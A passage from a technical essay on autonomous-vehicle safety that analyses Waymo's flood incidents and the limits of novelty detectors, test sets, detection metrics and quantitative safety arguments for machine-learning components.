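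Waymo may not have known that its cars would slow but not stop on faster roads, in which case this narrower scenario was in Area 3 until one of the April accidents. Or its engineers might have chosen the behaviour, since a car that stops on a fast road for every large puddle risks being hit from behind. The scenario would then have been in Area 2, with a risk that Waymo had misjudged. The notice doesn't settle the question, because its field for the cause is empty. Either way, the gap was in what Waymo knew about the car's response, not in what the car could recognise.

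The interim remedy kept the cars away from places and conditions with a high risk of flooding, so it depended on a separate weather alarm. On 20 May, a storm flooded streets in Atlanta. According to FOX 5 Atlanta's *Waymo suspends Atlanta service after sudden downpour traps driverless car*, an empty Waymo car got stuck before the National Weather Service had issued any warning and before Waymo's internal triggers could take effect. Waymo said the car encountered a flooded road and stopped. Engadget reports that people saw it driving through a heavily flooded street before it got stuck for about an hour.

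In the same storm, Rachael Knudsen, a videographer for the Atlanta Journal-Constitution, got stuck three times on what should have been a 20-minute ride, according to AJC's *Waymo Atlanta operations paused after robotaxis got stuck in flash floods* (2026). Her car first tried to pull over for safety and ended up in a flooded church car park, where a remote agent had to reverse it out. About 15 minutes later, it drove into a flooded road at normal speed. Under a bridge, it then took the lane with more water, although cars in the other lane were getting through.

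The church car park is an example of an unsafe fallback. Pulling over is usually a cautious response, but in a flood the water may be deeper at the edge of the road or in a car park than in the lane. On the second occasion, the car either failed to detect the water or failed to react to it, and only its logs could show which. The third mistake could have come from misjudging the depth or from poor planning. All of this happened after the recall, when Waymo knew that its cars had trouble with floods.

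Waymo did not answer the newspaper's question about what a car would do if a burst water main flooded the road. A weather-based restriction wouldn't help in that case, so the car would have to detect the water and stop by itself.

In November, Waymo paused service in San Francisco during a storm because several cars couldn't get through flooded streets and caused traffic jams (Campbell, 2026, *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck*). If the cars stopped because of the water, stopping was better than driving into a creek. But a stopped car can block an ambulance, so a developer can't count every stop as a safe outcome.

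### Why an alarm can still reduce risk

Novelty detectors can still be useful. A developer can reply that an alarm is worth having even if it doesn't catch every danger. If it makes 65% of hazardous novel encounters safe, only 35% remain hazardous instead of all of them, and it can do this for dangers that nobody at the company has thought of.

Novelty and error are different but related. In the experiment by Guérin and colleagues, the network's error rate rose from 6% on the original images to 20%, 45% and 62% as they made the images brighter. A car that drives more cautiously when its images look unusual is therefore more likely to be cautious when the network is wrong than one that does so at random. The novelty score of McAllister and colleagues shows that this doesn't hold for every score, but their collision predictors show what a detector can achieve when its developer targets the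 errors that matter.

The fallback can also be graded. A weak alarm might make the car slow down and leave a larger gap, which does little harm if the alarm is false. A stronger or persistent alarm might make it stop or request help from a remote operator. This graded response gives the car more time and distance before it has to decide, which improves the second step of the chain.

Whether the alarm lowers the overall risk depends on how much harm its unnecessary fallbacks cause. Suppose a fleet has ten hazardous novel encounters per million kilometres, and the alarm makes 6.5 of them safe. Suppose also that one in 1,000 unnecessary fallbacks creates a new hazard of similar severity, such as a rear-end collision. The alarm then lowers the overall risk if it causes fewer than 6,500 unnecessary fallbacks per million kilometres.

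The earlier target of one false alarm in 100 hours easily meets this condition. At an average of 40 km/h, it amounts to 250 unnecessary fallbacks per million kilometres, which create 0.25 new hazards. But suppose the developer can reach this target only with a threshold that cuts the detection rate from 90% to 2%, as in the single-frame example. The alarm then makes only 0.14 encounters safe over the same distance, so the car is slightly more dangerous with the detector than without it.

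The reply is therefore sound if the developer has tested the alarm and the fallback together, in conditions like those the cars will drive in. It supports the claim that the detector lowers the risk from some unknown scenarios, but not that little risk is left, because the remaining risk also depends on dangers that look familiar and on novelties that no test included.

Limiting the detector to relevant errors reduces false alarms, but it also makes the detector depend again on what the developer could foresee. McAllister and colleagues could ignore the black ceiling because they had decided in advance that collisions were what mattered and had trained their models on recorded collisions. A car with a similar predictor might treat a sheet of water as open road because there is nothing in it to hit. A detector that reacts to everything unfamiliar might flag the water, but it would also flag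 the ceiling.

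## What does a test of a novelty detector measure?

A detection rate of 95% depends as much on the 200 pictures in the test as on the detector. With 200 other pictures, the same detector might have scored 60% or 100%. An assessor therefore has to know where the pictures came from before drawing any conclusion about Area 3.

### Who chose the pictures?

A developer that cites the rate in its safety case infers that the detector will flag about 95% of the novel objects that the cars meet, because it flagged 95% of those in the test. This follows only if the test pictures are like a random sample of the novel objects on the road.

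The 200 pictures show only things the engineers put on a list, such as horse-drawn carriages, sofas and escaped zebras. An object that nobody thought of had no chance of selection, so the test result can't be generalised to such objects. A pollster can generalise from 1,000 voters to millions because any of those millions could have been sampled.

How the team collected the pictures therefore doesn't justify extending the 95% from known unknowns to unknown unknowns. The detection rate for unknown unknowns might be lower or even higher, since the things nobody thinks of may look stranger than a carriage. The developer can't learn which from the test.

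Testing on more pictures of the same kinds of object makes the estimated detection rate more precise, but the estimate still applies only to the kinds that the team collected. If the detector flags 190 of 200 pictures, the 95% confidence interval for the detection rate runs from about 91% to 97%. If it flags 19,000 of 20,000, the interval runs from 94.7% to 95.3%.

Even for those kinds, the interval can be too narrow. Suppose the 200 pictures show 20 kinds of object, with ten pictures of each, and all ten misses are pictures of clear plastic sheeting. The detector then catches 19 of the 20 kinds. If we treat kinds rather than pictures as the sample, the interval runs from about 76% to 99%.

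### The one-class problem

*Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases to Argue Safety* (Kläs, Jöckel and colleagues, 2022) uses the example of a component that recognises stop signs on public streets in Germany. The developer can test it on a representative sample of pictures of German stop signs. But infinitely many inputs are possible outside this scope, such as French streets or a future sign design, and nobody can sample those representatively. Kläs and colleagues therefore make the worst-case assumption that the component fails on all of them.

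A novelty detector has to separate novel inputs from familiar ones, but the developer has a representative sample of only the familiar ones, which makes this a one-class problem. The developer can measure the detector's false alarm rate and compare detectors on the same data, but Kläs and colleagues conclude that these tests don't give an absolute detection rate. They still recommend using such detectors, but doubt that the detection rate belongs in a quantitative safety argument.

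The test report gives a 5% false alarm rate and a 95% detection rate, but only the false alarm rate describes a known population. It comes from 10,000 familiar pictures, and another month of driving in the same conditions will produce more pictures like them. Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein (2023) faced the one-class problem when they built a test set for detectors in *In or Out?*. They concede that their choice of novel classes is not random, because no one can sample randomly from the concepts that a model might encounter.

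Suppose the kinds on the team's list make up 40% of the novel encounters on the road, and the detector flags 95% of those. That is 0.4 × 0.95, or 38%, of all novel encounters. The test does not cover the other 60%. The detector may flag none or all of them, so its overall detection rate could be anywhere from 38% to 98%.

| Listed kinds as a share of novel encounters | Lowest possible rate | Highest possible rate |
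|---|---|---|
| 90% | 85.5% | 95.5% |
| 40% | 38% | 98% |
| 10% | 9.5% | 99.5% |

The width of the range is the share of encounters that are not on the list. Improving the detector barely changes the range. If the detector flagged 99% of the listed kinds instead of 95%, the range in the middle row would become 39.6% to 99.6%.

The 40% is also a guess. To measure it, the developer would have to find out how often its cars meet novel things that nobody listed.

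### What AUROC hides

Research papers mostly summarise a detector by its AUROC, the area under a plot of the detection rate against the false alarm rate for every possible threshold. The tester can compute AUROC without choosing a threshold, although a detector in a car needs one.

Two detectors can both have an AUROC of 0.9 but differ in how many novel images they can flag without false alarms. Detector A gives 90% of novel images a higher score than any familiar image, and the remaining 10% a lower score than any familiar image. It can flag 90% of novel images without a false alarm. Detector B gives every novel image the same score, which is higher than the scores of 90% of familiar images and lower than the rest. It can't flag any novel images unless the developer accepts a false alarm rate of 10%. At ten frames a second, that means 3,600 false alarms an hour, which makes detector B useless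 in a car.

The bell curves from the wind turbine example, with averages of 0 and 3, give an AUROC of 0.98. But at the threshold that limits false alarms to one in 100 hours, the detector flags only 2% of single frames that contain the blade. No car could use a threshold with a false alarm rate above 5%, yet such thresholds take up 95% of the width of the ROC plot.

Papers often add a second figure, usually called FPR95, but define it in two opposite ways. *No True State-of-the-Art?* fixes the detection rate at 95% and reports the share of familiar images the detector wrongly flags. Bitterwolf and colleagues instead let 95% of familiar images pass and report the share of novel images that also pass. For example, if familiar scores have an average of 0 and a spread of 1, and novel scores have an average of 3 and a spread of 2, FPR95 is 61% by the first definition and 25% by the second.

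The definition with a fixed detection rate has another problem, because the tester needs the novel test images to find the threshold. At that threshold, the detector may catch far fewer than 95% of other novel objects. The alternative definition legitimately sets the threshold using familiar images, but at a false alarm rate much too high for a car.

None of these figures depends on how rare novel frames are. If one frame in 10,000 is novel, a detector with a detection rate of 95% and a false alarm rate of 5% raises more than 500 false alarms for every correct one.

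### Rankings that change with the test set

Researchers have doubted for years that a detection rate is mainly a property of the detector. Which of two detectors does better can change with the data. *No True State-of-the-Art?* compared four detectors on 16 pairs of familiar and novel image collections, and none of the four beat any other on all 16. The Mahalanobis method beat ODIN on 12 pairs, but on only three when the familiar collections were cut to a tenth of their size.

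Two artificial examples in the same paper show why. In one, the novel points lie far from both the familiar points and the boundary between the two familiar classes. The classifier is very confident there, so the softmax score has an AUROC of 0%, while a distance score has an AUROC of 100%. In the other, the novel points lie close to the boundary and near a few stray familiar points, and the softmax score reaches 100% while the distance score reaches only 32.5%. A developer could make either method look perfect by choosing which novel points to test.

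*A Less Biased Evaluation of Out-of-distribution Sample Detectors* (2018) found that the accuracy of existing detectors quickly fell toward chance as the test moved to realistic, high-dimensional images.

Researchers responded with a common benchmark, *OpenOOD v1.5* (2023), which reports results for nearly 40 methods on ImageNet-1K, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. It also tests whether a system can handle familiar objects in altered images while still detecting new classes. Using the same benchmark makes comparisons between detectors fairer, but somebody still selected the novel images.

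The results still vary with that selection. The table gives AUROC values, in percent, from *RankOOD* (2025). The familiar data is CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes. MDSEns combines Mahalanobis distances from several layers of the network.

| Novel images | Softmax | ODIN | MDSEns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 76.1 | 83.8 | 98.2 |
| House numbers (SVHN) | 78.4 | 74.5 | 53.8 |
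| Textures | 77.3 | 79.3 | 69.8 |
| Places (Places365) | 79.2 | 79.5 | 42.3 |
| Other small photographs (CIFAR-10) | 78.5 | 78.2 | 43.9 |

A developer who tested only with handwritten digits would choose MDSEns and report an almost perfect result, even though the detector does worse than guessing on photographs of places.

These reversals persist among newer detectors based on vision-language models. *Level, Sharpness, and Corpus* (2026) found that which of these detectors performs best depends on the kind of familiar images. In 33 of 39 comparisons, the probability that the winner really was the best exceeded 95%, so chance doesn't explain the changes.

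### Familiar objects among the novel ones

Some test images treated as novel contain objects from known classes. Bitterwolf and colleagues inspected 400 random images from each of the common test sets for ImageNet-1K and looked for objects from its 1,000 classes. They found such objects in 59.5% of the Places images, 57.0% of the Species images and 25.6% of the Textures images, but in only 2.5% of the images from a set of plant photographs. For example, a hayfield in Places contains hay, which is an ImageNet class, and a picture under "striped" in Textures may show a zebra, which is another.

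Familiar images in the test set make detectors look worse than they are. A perfect detector would flag only the 43% of Species images that are novel and appear to miss the other 57%. When Bitterwolf and colleagues removed the familiar images, the share of misses fell by more than half in some cases.

The test also penalises better models. In one picture of a flying fox, a strong network recognised the oranges in the background, which are an ImageNet class, so this counted as a miss. A weaker network misclassified the animal as a squirrel monkey, but with low confidence, so this counted as a success.

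To fix this, Bitterwolf and colleagues built NINCO, a set of 5,879 images in 64 classes, and checked every image by hand. They also made simple artificial images to expose weaknesses that could matter if, for example, a camera fails. Many detectors performed poorly on these, particularly those that did well on natural photographs.

Novelty is harder to define for road scenes. Bitterwolf and colleagues treat an image as novel only if it contains no familiar object, which would exclude a picture of a sofa on a motorway because it also contains lanes, lorries and road signs. A developer therefore has to define novelty by object or by region of the image, and two developers with different definitions can get different detection rates from the same drive. If a detector is built on a model trained on pictures from the web, it may also be unclear which objects are new to the model.

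### Do the scores measure novelty at all?

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that better test sets won't solve the problem, because the usual scores don't measure novelty. A distance score measures whether an image has unusual features, and a softmax or energy score measures whether the classifier's output is uncertain. A novel image can have ordinary features and still be classified with high confidence.

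In one experiment, a network trained to distinguish aeroplanes, cats and trucks was shown dogs. The Mahalanobis distance detected the dogs as novel with an AUROC of 0.537, barely better than guessing. The network's training hadn't required it to separate dogs from cats, so its features for the two overlapped, and no distance score based on those features could have told them apart.

A classifier's uncertainty is an unreliable sign that an image is novel. Familiar ImageNet photographs that show several objects make a classifier unsure because more than one answer is correct. Pictures of striped textures are novel, but the classifier is as confident about them as about familiar images. Li and colleagues tested 14 networks with thresholds that let 95% of familiar images pass. On average, scores based on the networks' outputs missed more than 60% of the novel images.

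They also tuned a detector on known unknowns by letting the Mahalanobis method use the novel test images to select the most useful features. This raised its AUROC by more than 10 points on average, but the features that worked best for one novel collection made detection worse on others. A developer who tunes a detector on carriages and sofas may therefore make it less likely to catch something that isn't on the list.

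Adding an "anything else" class has a similar weakness. Li and colleagues trained a network on keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of "anything else". The network put bottles and cans into that class, but not hamsters and mice, which are more like porcupines. If the test set had contained only bottles and cans, the method would have appeared to work.

Larger networks help because they learn more varied features, so fewer novel objects produce the same features as familiar ones. But progress on the hardest test was slow. Even for the largest network, which had trained on internet-scale data, overlapping features kept the best achievable AUROC more than five points below perfect.

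### What theory rules out

No detector that judges each input by a single score can catch every kind of novelty, so the choice of test set will always matter for such detectors. Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath (2021) prove in *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models* that, if novel inputs can be anything, then for every score there are novel distributions on which the detection rate equals the false alarm rate at every threshold, which is no better than guessing. This is true even if the developer knows the distribution of familiar inputs exactly.

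The proof works because different inputs can have the same score. Suppose a car's normal drive consists of 100 equally common views of an empty road, all with the same score. If the camera freezes, the car keeps receiving one of these views. The inputs now follow a very different distribution, but their scores are the same as before, so no threshold can separate the frozen picture from a normal drive. A detector that compares consecutive frames would catch the frozen picture, but the result then applies to its score for the whole sequence, so it will miss some other change.

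Zhang and colleagues conclude that a performance claim makes sense only for a specified set of possible novelties, which a developer can't provide for unknown unknowns. They don't claim that cars will meet the novelties that defeat a given detector. They are also less pessimistic about density methods than this result suggests. A network trained on pictures of clothing can rate handwritten digits as more probable than clothing, but they attribute this mainly to errors in the network's estimates. If familiar and novel inputs never overlap, an exact density would separate them perfectly.

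In practice, the developer has to learn the familiar region from examples. In *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, Fang, Li and colleagues (2024) study when this is possible. They call detection learnable if an algorithm that sees only familiar data approaches the best detector in its class as it gets more of that data. The same algorithm must do this for every permitted combination of familiar and novel distributions.

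If every combination is permitted, detection is not learnable, because the same image might be familiar or novel. Fang and colleagues then rule out any overlap and show that detection is still not learnable under three assumptions:

- The class of detectors has a finite VC dimension, a measure of how complicated its rules can be. This is normally true of neural networks.
- For every input, the class contains at least one detector that would flag it.
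- There is no limit to how many different inputs a detector in the class can accept as familiar.

Detection can become learnable if one of these assumptions fails. For example, there are only finitely many digital images of a given size, which limits how many a detector can accept. But for a single familiar class, the theorem then requires the available detectors to include almost every possible way of dividing those images into familiar and novel, and no network of practical size can represent that many divisions. Fang and colleagues conclude that nobody should expect one algorithm to work everywhere.

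Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, prove that a lack of overlap between familiar and novel inputs does not guarantee that a detector can be learned, even when any detector is allowed. But one can be learned if every novel input lies more than a known distance τ from every familiar one. The detector then accepts everything within τ of a training example and flags the rest. It never misses a novel input, and its false alarms become rarer as the examples fill the familiar region. If the size of that region has a known limit, the developer can calculate in advance how many examples the detector needs.

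This guarantee against misses depends on an assumption about inputs that nobody has seen. Novel objects close to the training data, like the dogs whose features overlapped with those of cats, are the hardest for detectors and may violate that assumption. Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that detectors may do well in practice partly because real data and the benchmarks have favourable properties such as this separation. If so, a high detection rate may reflect how far the test images happen to lie from the familiar ones.

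### Held-out classes and independent testers

A developer can avoid choosing exotic objects by leaving out of training a class that the perception model would normally learn. The developer might train the network without motorcycles, count the motorcycles that the detector flags, and repeat this with every other class. *No True State-of-the-Art?* mentions such a benchmark as a more specific alternative to the usual tests.

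Holding out a class resembles the reasoning behind Good–Turing, where we removed one encounter at a time from the log. But Good–Turing worked because the next encounter comes from the same source as those in the log. Engineers put motorcycles on the list of classes because they are common and important, so the held-out class is another known unknown rather than an unknown unknown, which is missing from the list because nobody thought of it. The test also uses networks that will never be in a car, and a detector's results can change considerably from one version of a network to the next.

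An independent test team is a stronger answer. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* calls for independent testers before a model goes into service, and for test data that the developers can't use in training. This prevents the developers from tuning the detector to the test. The test can also measure how the detector handles objects that the developers never considered.

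But somebody still had to think of those objects. If the testers read the same accident reports and drive on the same roads as the developers, they will tend to overlook the same things.

The two lists can give a rough estimate of how many kinds of novelty both teams missed. Suppose the developers list 50 kinds and the testers list 40, with 20 kinds on both lists. The testers thought of 20 of the developers' 50 kinds, or 40%. If their 40 kinds are also 40% of all kinds, there are 100 in total. The two lists cover 70 of these, so 30 are on neither list. This assumes that the teams work independently and that every kind is equally easy to think of. But both teams will think of the obvious kinds, so the overlap is too large and the estimate of 30 is too low. The estimate also doesn't show how often cars meet the missing kinds.

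### Conformal guarantees

Conformal methods have a mathematical guarantee that holds for any distribution of familiar inputs. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) describes a version for outliers. As before, the developer sorts the scores of n familiar inputs, but now sets the threshold at the score in position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, where α is the highest acceptable false alarm rate. With 10,000 inputs and an α of 5%, the threshold is the 9,501st score instead of the 9,500th.

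The detector will then flag a new familiar input with a probability of at most 5%. This guarantee requires the new input to come from the same source as the 10,000, so it may no longer hold after the first snowfall. It also covers only false alarms. Suppose the score is a random number unrelated to the image. The detector would still meet the guarantee, flagging about 5% of familiar images, but it would miss about 95% of novel ones.

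### Sampling from fleet logs

The developer can also build the test set from a random sample of encounters recorded on the road. Reviewers watch the sample and mark every novel encounter, without knowing what the detector flagged. If one encounter in 10,000 is novel, they have to watch about a million to find 100 novel ones, which takes more than 8,000 hours at half a minute each. If the detector flagged 70 of the 100, its estimated detection rate is 70%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 60% to 78%.

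This rate is much better evidence than the 95% from the chosen pictures. Every recorded encounter had the same chance of selection, so the rate also applies to other novel encounters under the same conditions, including those with objects nobody has listed. The known-unknowns argument applies to test sets that people assemble, not to random samples of what the cars meet.

The sample has to be random rather than drawn from the detector's alarms. The reviewers also have to recognise what is novel to the model, which is not always obvious to a person. The developer can test an updated detector on the same recordings. But once the engineers have used the 100 novel encounters to improve the detector, those encounters are known unknowns, and the next test needs a new sample.

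Conditions also change over time. Kläs and colleagues use fleet data to estimate how often their stop sign component will operate outside its scope, but they combine the data with pessimistic expert judgement because statistics alone are usually not enough.

For Area 3, the biggest limitation is that most novel encounters are probably harmless, like the roll of carpet. If one in 50 is hazardous, the 100 novel encounters include about two hazardous ones, which is too few to estimate a detection rate. To find 100 hazardous ones, the reviewers would have to watch 50 million encounters, or more than 400,000 hours of recordings. The team could include more encounters with hard braking and correct for this in the calculation, but that helps only with dangers that made the car or a safety driver brake.

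## Can a detection rate enter a quantitative safety argument?

A detection rate can count in a quantitative safety argument if the developer can sample the cases it refers to. In such an argument for their stop sign component, Kläs and colleagues give credit for alarms about failures on German streets and for a GPS check, but not for a learned novelty detector.

### A budget of 2,000 failures

An unsafe outcome in this example is a stop sign that the component misses without warning the rest of the car that it may be wrong. Kläs and colleagues set the target at 0.002, or 2,000 unsafe outcomes per million stop signs, and require 99.99% confidence. The calculation has four inputs:

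- s is the component's failure rate inside its intended scope, which is public streets in Germany.
- o is the chance that the component is being used outside this scope.
- d is the share of in-scope failures that an alarm catches while the car drives.
- e is the share of out-of-scope cases that an alarm catches.

Under the worst-case assumption that the component fails on everything outside its scope, the probability of an unsafe outcome is at most

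s(1 − o)(1 − d) + o(1 − e).

Kläs and colleagues write the first term as s(1 − o − d), which makes the total smaller by s × o × d. With their numbers, the difference is less than one unsafe outcome per million stop signs.

If the car never leaves the scope and has no alarms, s can be as high as 0.002, which would be 200 misses in a test with 100,000 pictures of stop signs. To be 99.99% confident that s is within this limit, however, the developer has to observe fewer than 149 misses.

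Kläs and colleagues then set o at 0.0005, so 500 of every million stop signs are out of scope and count as failures. This leaves 1,500 failures for German streets. Next they add an alarm that caught 85 of about 200 in-scope failures in a test (42.5%), but with so few failures the developer can claim only about 30% at the required confidence. With 30% of failures caught, the component may now make about 2,100 of them.

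Finally, they assume that half of the out-of-scope cases are cars outside Germany and that a GPS check recognises 99% of these, so e is 0.495. Out-of-scope failures then fall from 500 to about 250, and the component may fail about 2,500 times on German streets.

The last column of the table shows the allowed failure rate if one in 1,000 test labels is wrong and every wrong label hides a failure.

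| Evidence considered | Allowed failure rate in tests | With wrong labels |
|---|---|---|
| Testing alone | 0.0020 | 0.0010 |
| Chance of being out of scope | 0.0015 | 0.0005 |
| Alarm for in-scope failures | 0.0021 | 0.0011 |
| GPS check | 0.0025 | 0.0015 |

The loss from the wrong labels is more than twice the gain from the GPS check. A developer that needs more evidence may therefore gain more by checking its labels than by adding another detector.

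The formula also counts a failure as safe whenever an alarm catches it. If only 80% of the alarms come in time and the fallback then works in 90% of cases, as in the earlier example, d falls from 0.30 to 0.216, and the allowed rate in the third row drops from 0.0021 to 0.0019.

### Why the GPS check earns credit

The developer knows where the German border is, so it can list the positions where the GPS check should raise an alarm and test the receiver there. Fleet data show how often cars cross the border. The 50% share still involves expert judgement, but about a known event.

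A learned novelty detector is meant to catch the other out-of-scope cases, such as a redesigned stop sign, but the developer has no representative sample of them. Kläs and colleagues therefore recommend such a detector as the "last line of defense" but do not quantify its contribution to the safety argument.

Other rule-based checks can earn credit in the same way as GPS. For example, the car can compare its speed, the brightness of the camera image or the age of its map with fixed limits. But someone has to know about a limit before the car can check it, so this credit covers only known ways of leaving the scope, not the unknown unknowns for which the developer wanted a novelty detector.

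A safety case can still include the detector without giving it a number. Kläs and colleagues divide their safety argument into two lines. The first has to show that the numerical target is met, and the second that the developer has reduced the risk as far as reasonably practicable. A learned detector fits the second line, where the developer has to justify choosing this detector and explain what it would cost to do more.

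### When the target depends on the detector

When o is 0.0005, Kläs and colleagues don't need to give the learned detector any credit. Even if every out-of-scope case went undetected, these cases would use up only a quarter of the budget. The result is different if o is 0.003, a value they don't consider.

Of a million stop signs, 3,000 are then out of scope, but the target allows only 2,000 unsafe outcomes. Even a component that never fails on German streets misses the target unless an alarm catches at least 1,000 of the 3,000. In the formula, s is zero, so e must be at least one third to keep 0.003 × (1 − e) at or below 0.002.

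The GPS check alone would be enough if half of these out-of-scope cases were abroad. But suppose only a fifth are, because most are new sign designs and unfamiliar street scenes in Germany. GPS then catches 594 cases, and the learned detector has to catch at least 406 of the remaining 2,406, or 17%.

An assessor may well believe that a detector that flagged 95% of the novel objects in its test will catch 17% of novel objects outside the test, but this is a judgement and not a measurement. Some detectors in the previous chapter's comparisons were almost perfect on one set of novel images and worse than guessing on another. In the wind turbine blade example, a threshold strict enough for a car reduced the detection rate to 2%.

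A developer that enters 95% for e, without any GPS check, calculates only 150 unsafe outcomes from the 3,000 cases and concludes that the component can fail another 1,850 times on German streets. If the detector actually catches 30%, the out-of-scope cases alone cause 2,100 unsafe outcomes, and the car misses the target even if the component never fails in Germany.

### Where the chance of leaving the scope comes from

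The result depends on o as much as on e. Kläs and colleagues estimate o from past vehicle locations, recorded images and how often traffic signs have changed, and add pessimistic expert judgement. They also let o rise over time, as new buildings and road users appear. If o started at 0.0005 and rose by 0.0005 a year, out-of-scope cases would use up the whole target after three years.

Kläs and colleagues treat "scope" as another name for the ODD, but they also count a redesigned stop sign on a German street as out of scope. The scope therefore includes only those parts of the ODD that the test pictures represent. An unknown unsafe scenario can contribute to either term of the formula. It raises s if it is common enough to turn up in a random sample of German streets, and it belongs in o if it arises from something that the sample doesn't represent.

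A developer can check its estimate of o with a random sample from the fleet. If reviewers look at about 18,400 stop signs and find none out of scope, o is below 0.0005 with 99.99% confidence. This is feasible, but the sample must not come from the component's own detections, because it would leave out the redesigned signs that the component missed. The signs must also be independent, because a thousand pictures from one holiday in France provide little more information than one about how often cars leave Germany.

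### When the detector and the model fail together

The advantage of the worst-case assumption is that the developer doesn't need to know whether the component and the detector fail on the same out-of-scope inputs. But the assumption is very pessimistic, since many foreign stop signs look like German ones.

Suppose the developer assumes instead that the component fails on 20% of out-of-scope signs and the detector misses 30% of them. If these failures are independent, both occur on 6% of out-of-scope signs. But if the detector misses every sign on which the component fails, both occur on 20%. With o at 0.003, these rates give 180 and 600 unsafe outcomes per million, respectively. The developer would need a representative sample of out-of-scope signs to find out which figure is closer.

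Detectors will probably fail on some of the same inputs as the networks they supervise, because many of them use the network's internal features. If the network represents an unfamiliar sign as an advertisement, both can go wrong at once. *Safety design concepts for statistical machine learning components* (2020) points out that IEC 61508, a general functional safety standard, requires sufficient independence between a learned component and its safety monitor. Engineers also have to analyse common causes of failure. A detector that uses the network's features would have difficulty meeting the independence requirement.

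Using a different sensor and method doesn't settle the matter. Terrosi, Strigini and Bondavalli (2022), in *Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors*, simulated a car with a learned controller and a separate emergency brake that used LiDAR data and no machine learning. They tested five versions of the controller, each with more training than the last, in 2,400 scenarios.

In default traffic, the second version crashed 0.50 times per kilometre without the brake, and the fifth crashed 0.29 times. But the share of crashes that the brake prevented fell from 76% to 57%, because the fifth version had mostly learned to avoid crashes that were easy to prevent. With the brake, the crash rate barely changed, from 0.120 to 0.125 per kilometre. In traffic with twice as many vehicles, the fifth version crashed 26% less often than the second when neither had the brake, but 18% more often when both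 did.

A developer that had measured the brake with the second version and reused the result for the fifth would have underestimated the crash rate by 39%. Terrosi and colleagues stress that their simulated car was immature and that they don't know how common such surprises are in real cars. Their brake was also not a novelty detector, but the same problem affects d in the formula because retraining can lower s and d at the same time.

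The developer should test the model and its monitor as a pair after every change. *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors* (2022) proposes three measures for such a pair: how much safety the monitor adds, how much hazard remains, and how much the monitor reduces the system's availability. The remaining hazard is the measure that matters for the safety target, but it is only as representative as the test data.

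### Conservative Bayesian bounds

Bayesian methods let an assessor combine test results with earlier evidence, such as a careful development process. The assessor starts with a prior, which gives the probability of each possible failure rate, and updates it with the test results. Justifying the prior is difficult. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) warns that priors chosen for mathematical convenience can lead to predictions that are far too optimistic.

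In conservative Bayesian inference, the assessor states only the beliefs that the evidence supports and then calculates with the least favourable prior that fits them. Suppose an assessor is 90% confident that a component fails at most once in 10,000 decisions, and wants to be 95% confident that it fails less than once in 1,000. The least favourable prior puts the 90% at exactly one in 10,000 and the remaining 10% just above one in 1,000. After n decisions without a failure, the odds in favour of the better rate are

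9 × (0.9999 / 0.999)ⁿ.

The odds have to reach 19 to 1. If the assessor starts out 90% confident, that takes 830 decisions, compared with 3,000 under the rule of three. Starting from 50% confidence would take about 3,270. Most of the reduction therefore comes from the assessor's prior confidence, and it is hard to see what evidence would support 90% for a detector that has to catch unknown unknowns.

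Earlier work of this kind also gave software credit for possibly having no faults. In *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems* (2023), Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues consider fault-free machine learning unlikely because failures are too easy to find.

*The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) applies conservative Bayesian inference to a monitor that either allows a planned manoeuvre or intervenes. It distinguishes false alarms from missed alarms, which makes a large difference after even a single monitor failure.

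Suppose the one failure is a missed alarm. If the assessor has no evidence that a good monitor would ever miss an alarm, then under the least favourable prior the miss proves that the monitor is bad. Confidence falls to zero, and later successes cannot restore it. If the assessor can justify a tiny minimum rate for each type of failure, confidence can recover, but slowly. In one example, a failure after about 900 billion correct decisions requires another 10 trillion without a failure. If 1,000 cars drove day and night, each making ten decisions a second, they would need about 32 years to make that many.

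An assessor who knows that a failure happened, but not which type, would calculate a recovery about 1,000 times faster than one who knows the type. The missing information makes the result more optimistic, so Salako and Muhammad recommend calculating the result for every possible combination of failure types and using the worst.

Their failure rates are fractions of all decisions, not just those that needed an alarm. For a novelty detector, the rate of missed alarms is then the probability that an input is out of scope and the detector misses it, o(1 − e). This is the second term of the stop sign formula, so the developer can estimate it directly without knowing e. If reviewers check about 37,000 random stop signs and find no out-of-scope case without an alarm, this term is below 0.00025 with 99.99% confidence. That is about as good as the result with the GPS check.

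If o is 0.0005, only about 18 of these signs would be out of scope, and the detector would have to flag all of them. The result would be valid even for objects nobody had thought of, but only while conditions stay the same. Salako and Muhammad likewise restrict their results to periods between significant software updates or changes in the environment.

They also find that if the assessor has any doubt that successive decisions are independent, worst-case confidence first rises with the number of failure-free decisions and then falls back towards zero. A very long run without failures could mean only that the car has been in easy conditions the whole time.

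### Subjective logic

Herd and Burton (2024), in *Can you trust your ML metrics?*, use subjective logic to keep a lack of evidence visible in the calculation. An opinion about a claim consists of belief, disbelief and uncertainty, which add up to 1. With r successes and f failures, they are

r / (r + f + 2), f / (r + f + 2) and 2 / (r + f + 2).

This gives 94% belief, 5% disbelief and 1% uncertainty for a detector that flagged 190 of 200 novel pictures. The uncertainty is low because it depends only on the number of pictures, not on where they came from.

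Herd and Burton therefore discount the opinion by how much the assessor trusts the evidence behind it. In the usual form of this rule, the assessor multiplies belief and disbelief by that trust and adds the amount removed to the uncertainty. If the assessor has 50% belief that the test pictures represent what the car will meet, belief in the detector falls to 47% and uncertainty rises to just over 50%. A blog post from Fraunhofer, the German research organisation where Herd and Burton did this work, gives an example with a smaller discount. A measured recall (the share of relevant objects found) of 98% becomes 96% as a conservative estimate, and about 95% once doubts about the model's calibration are included.

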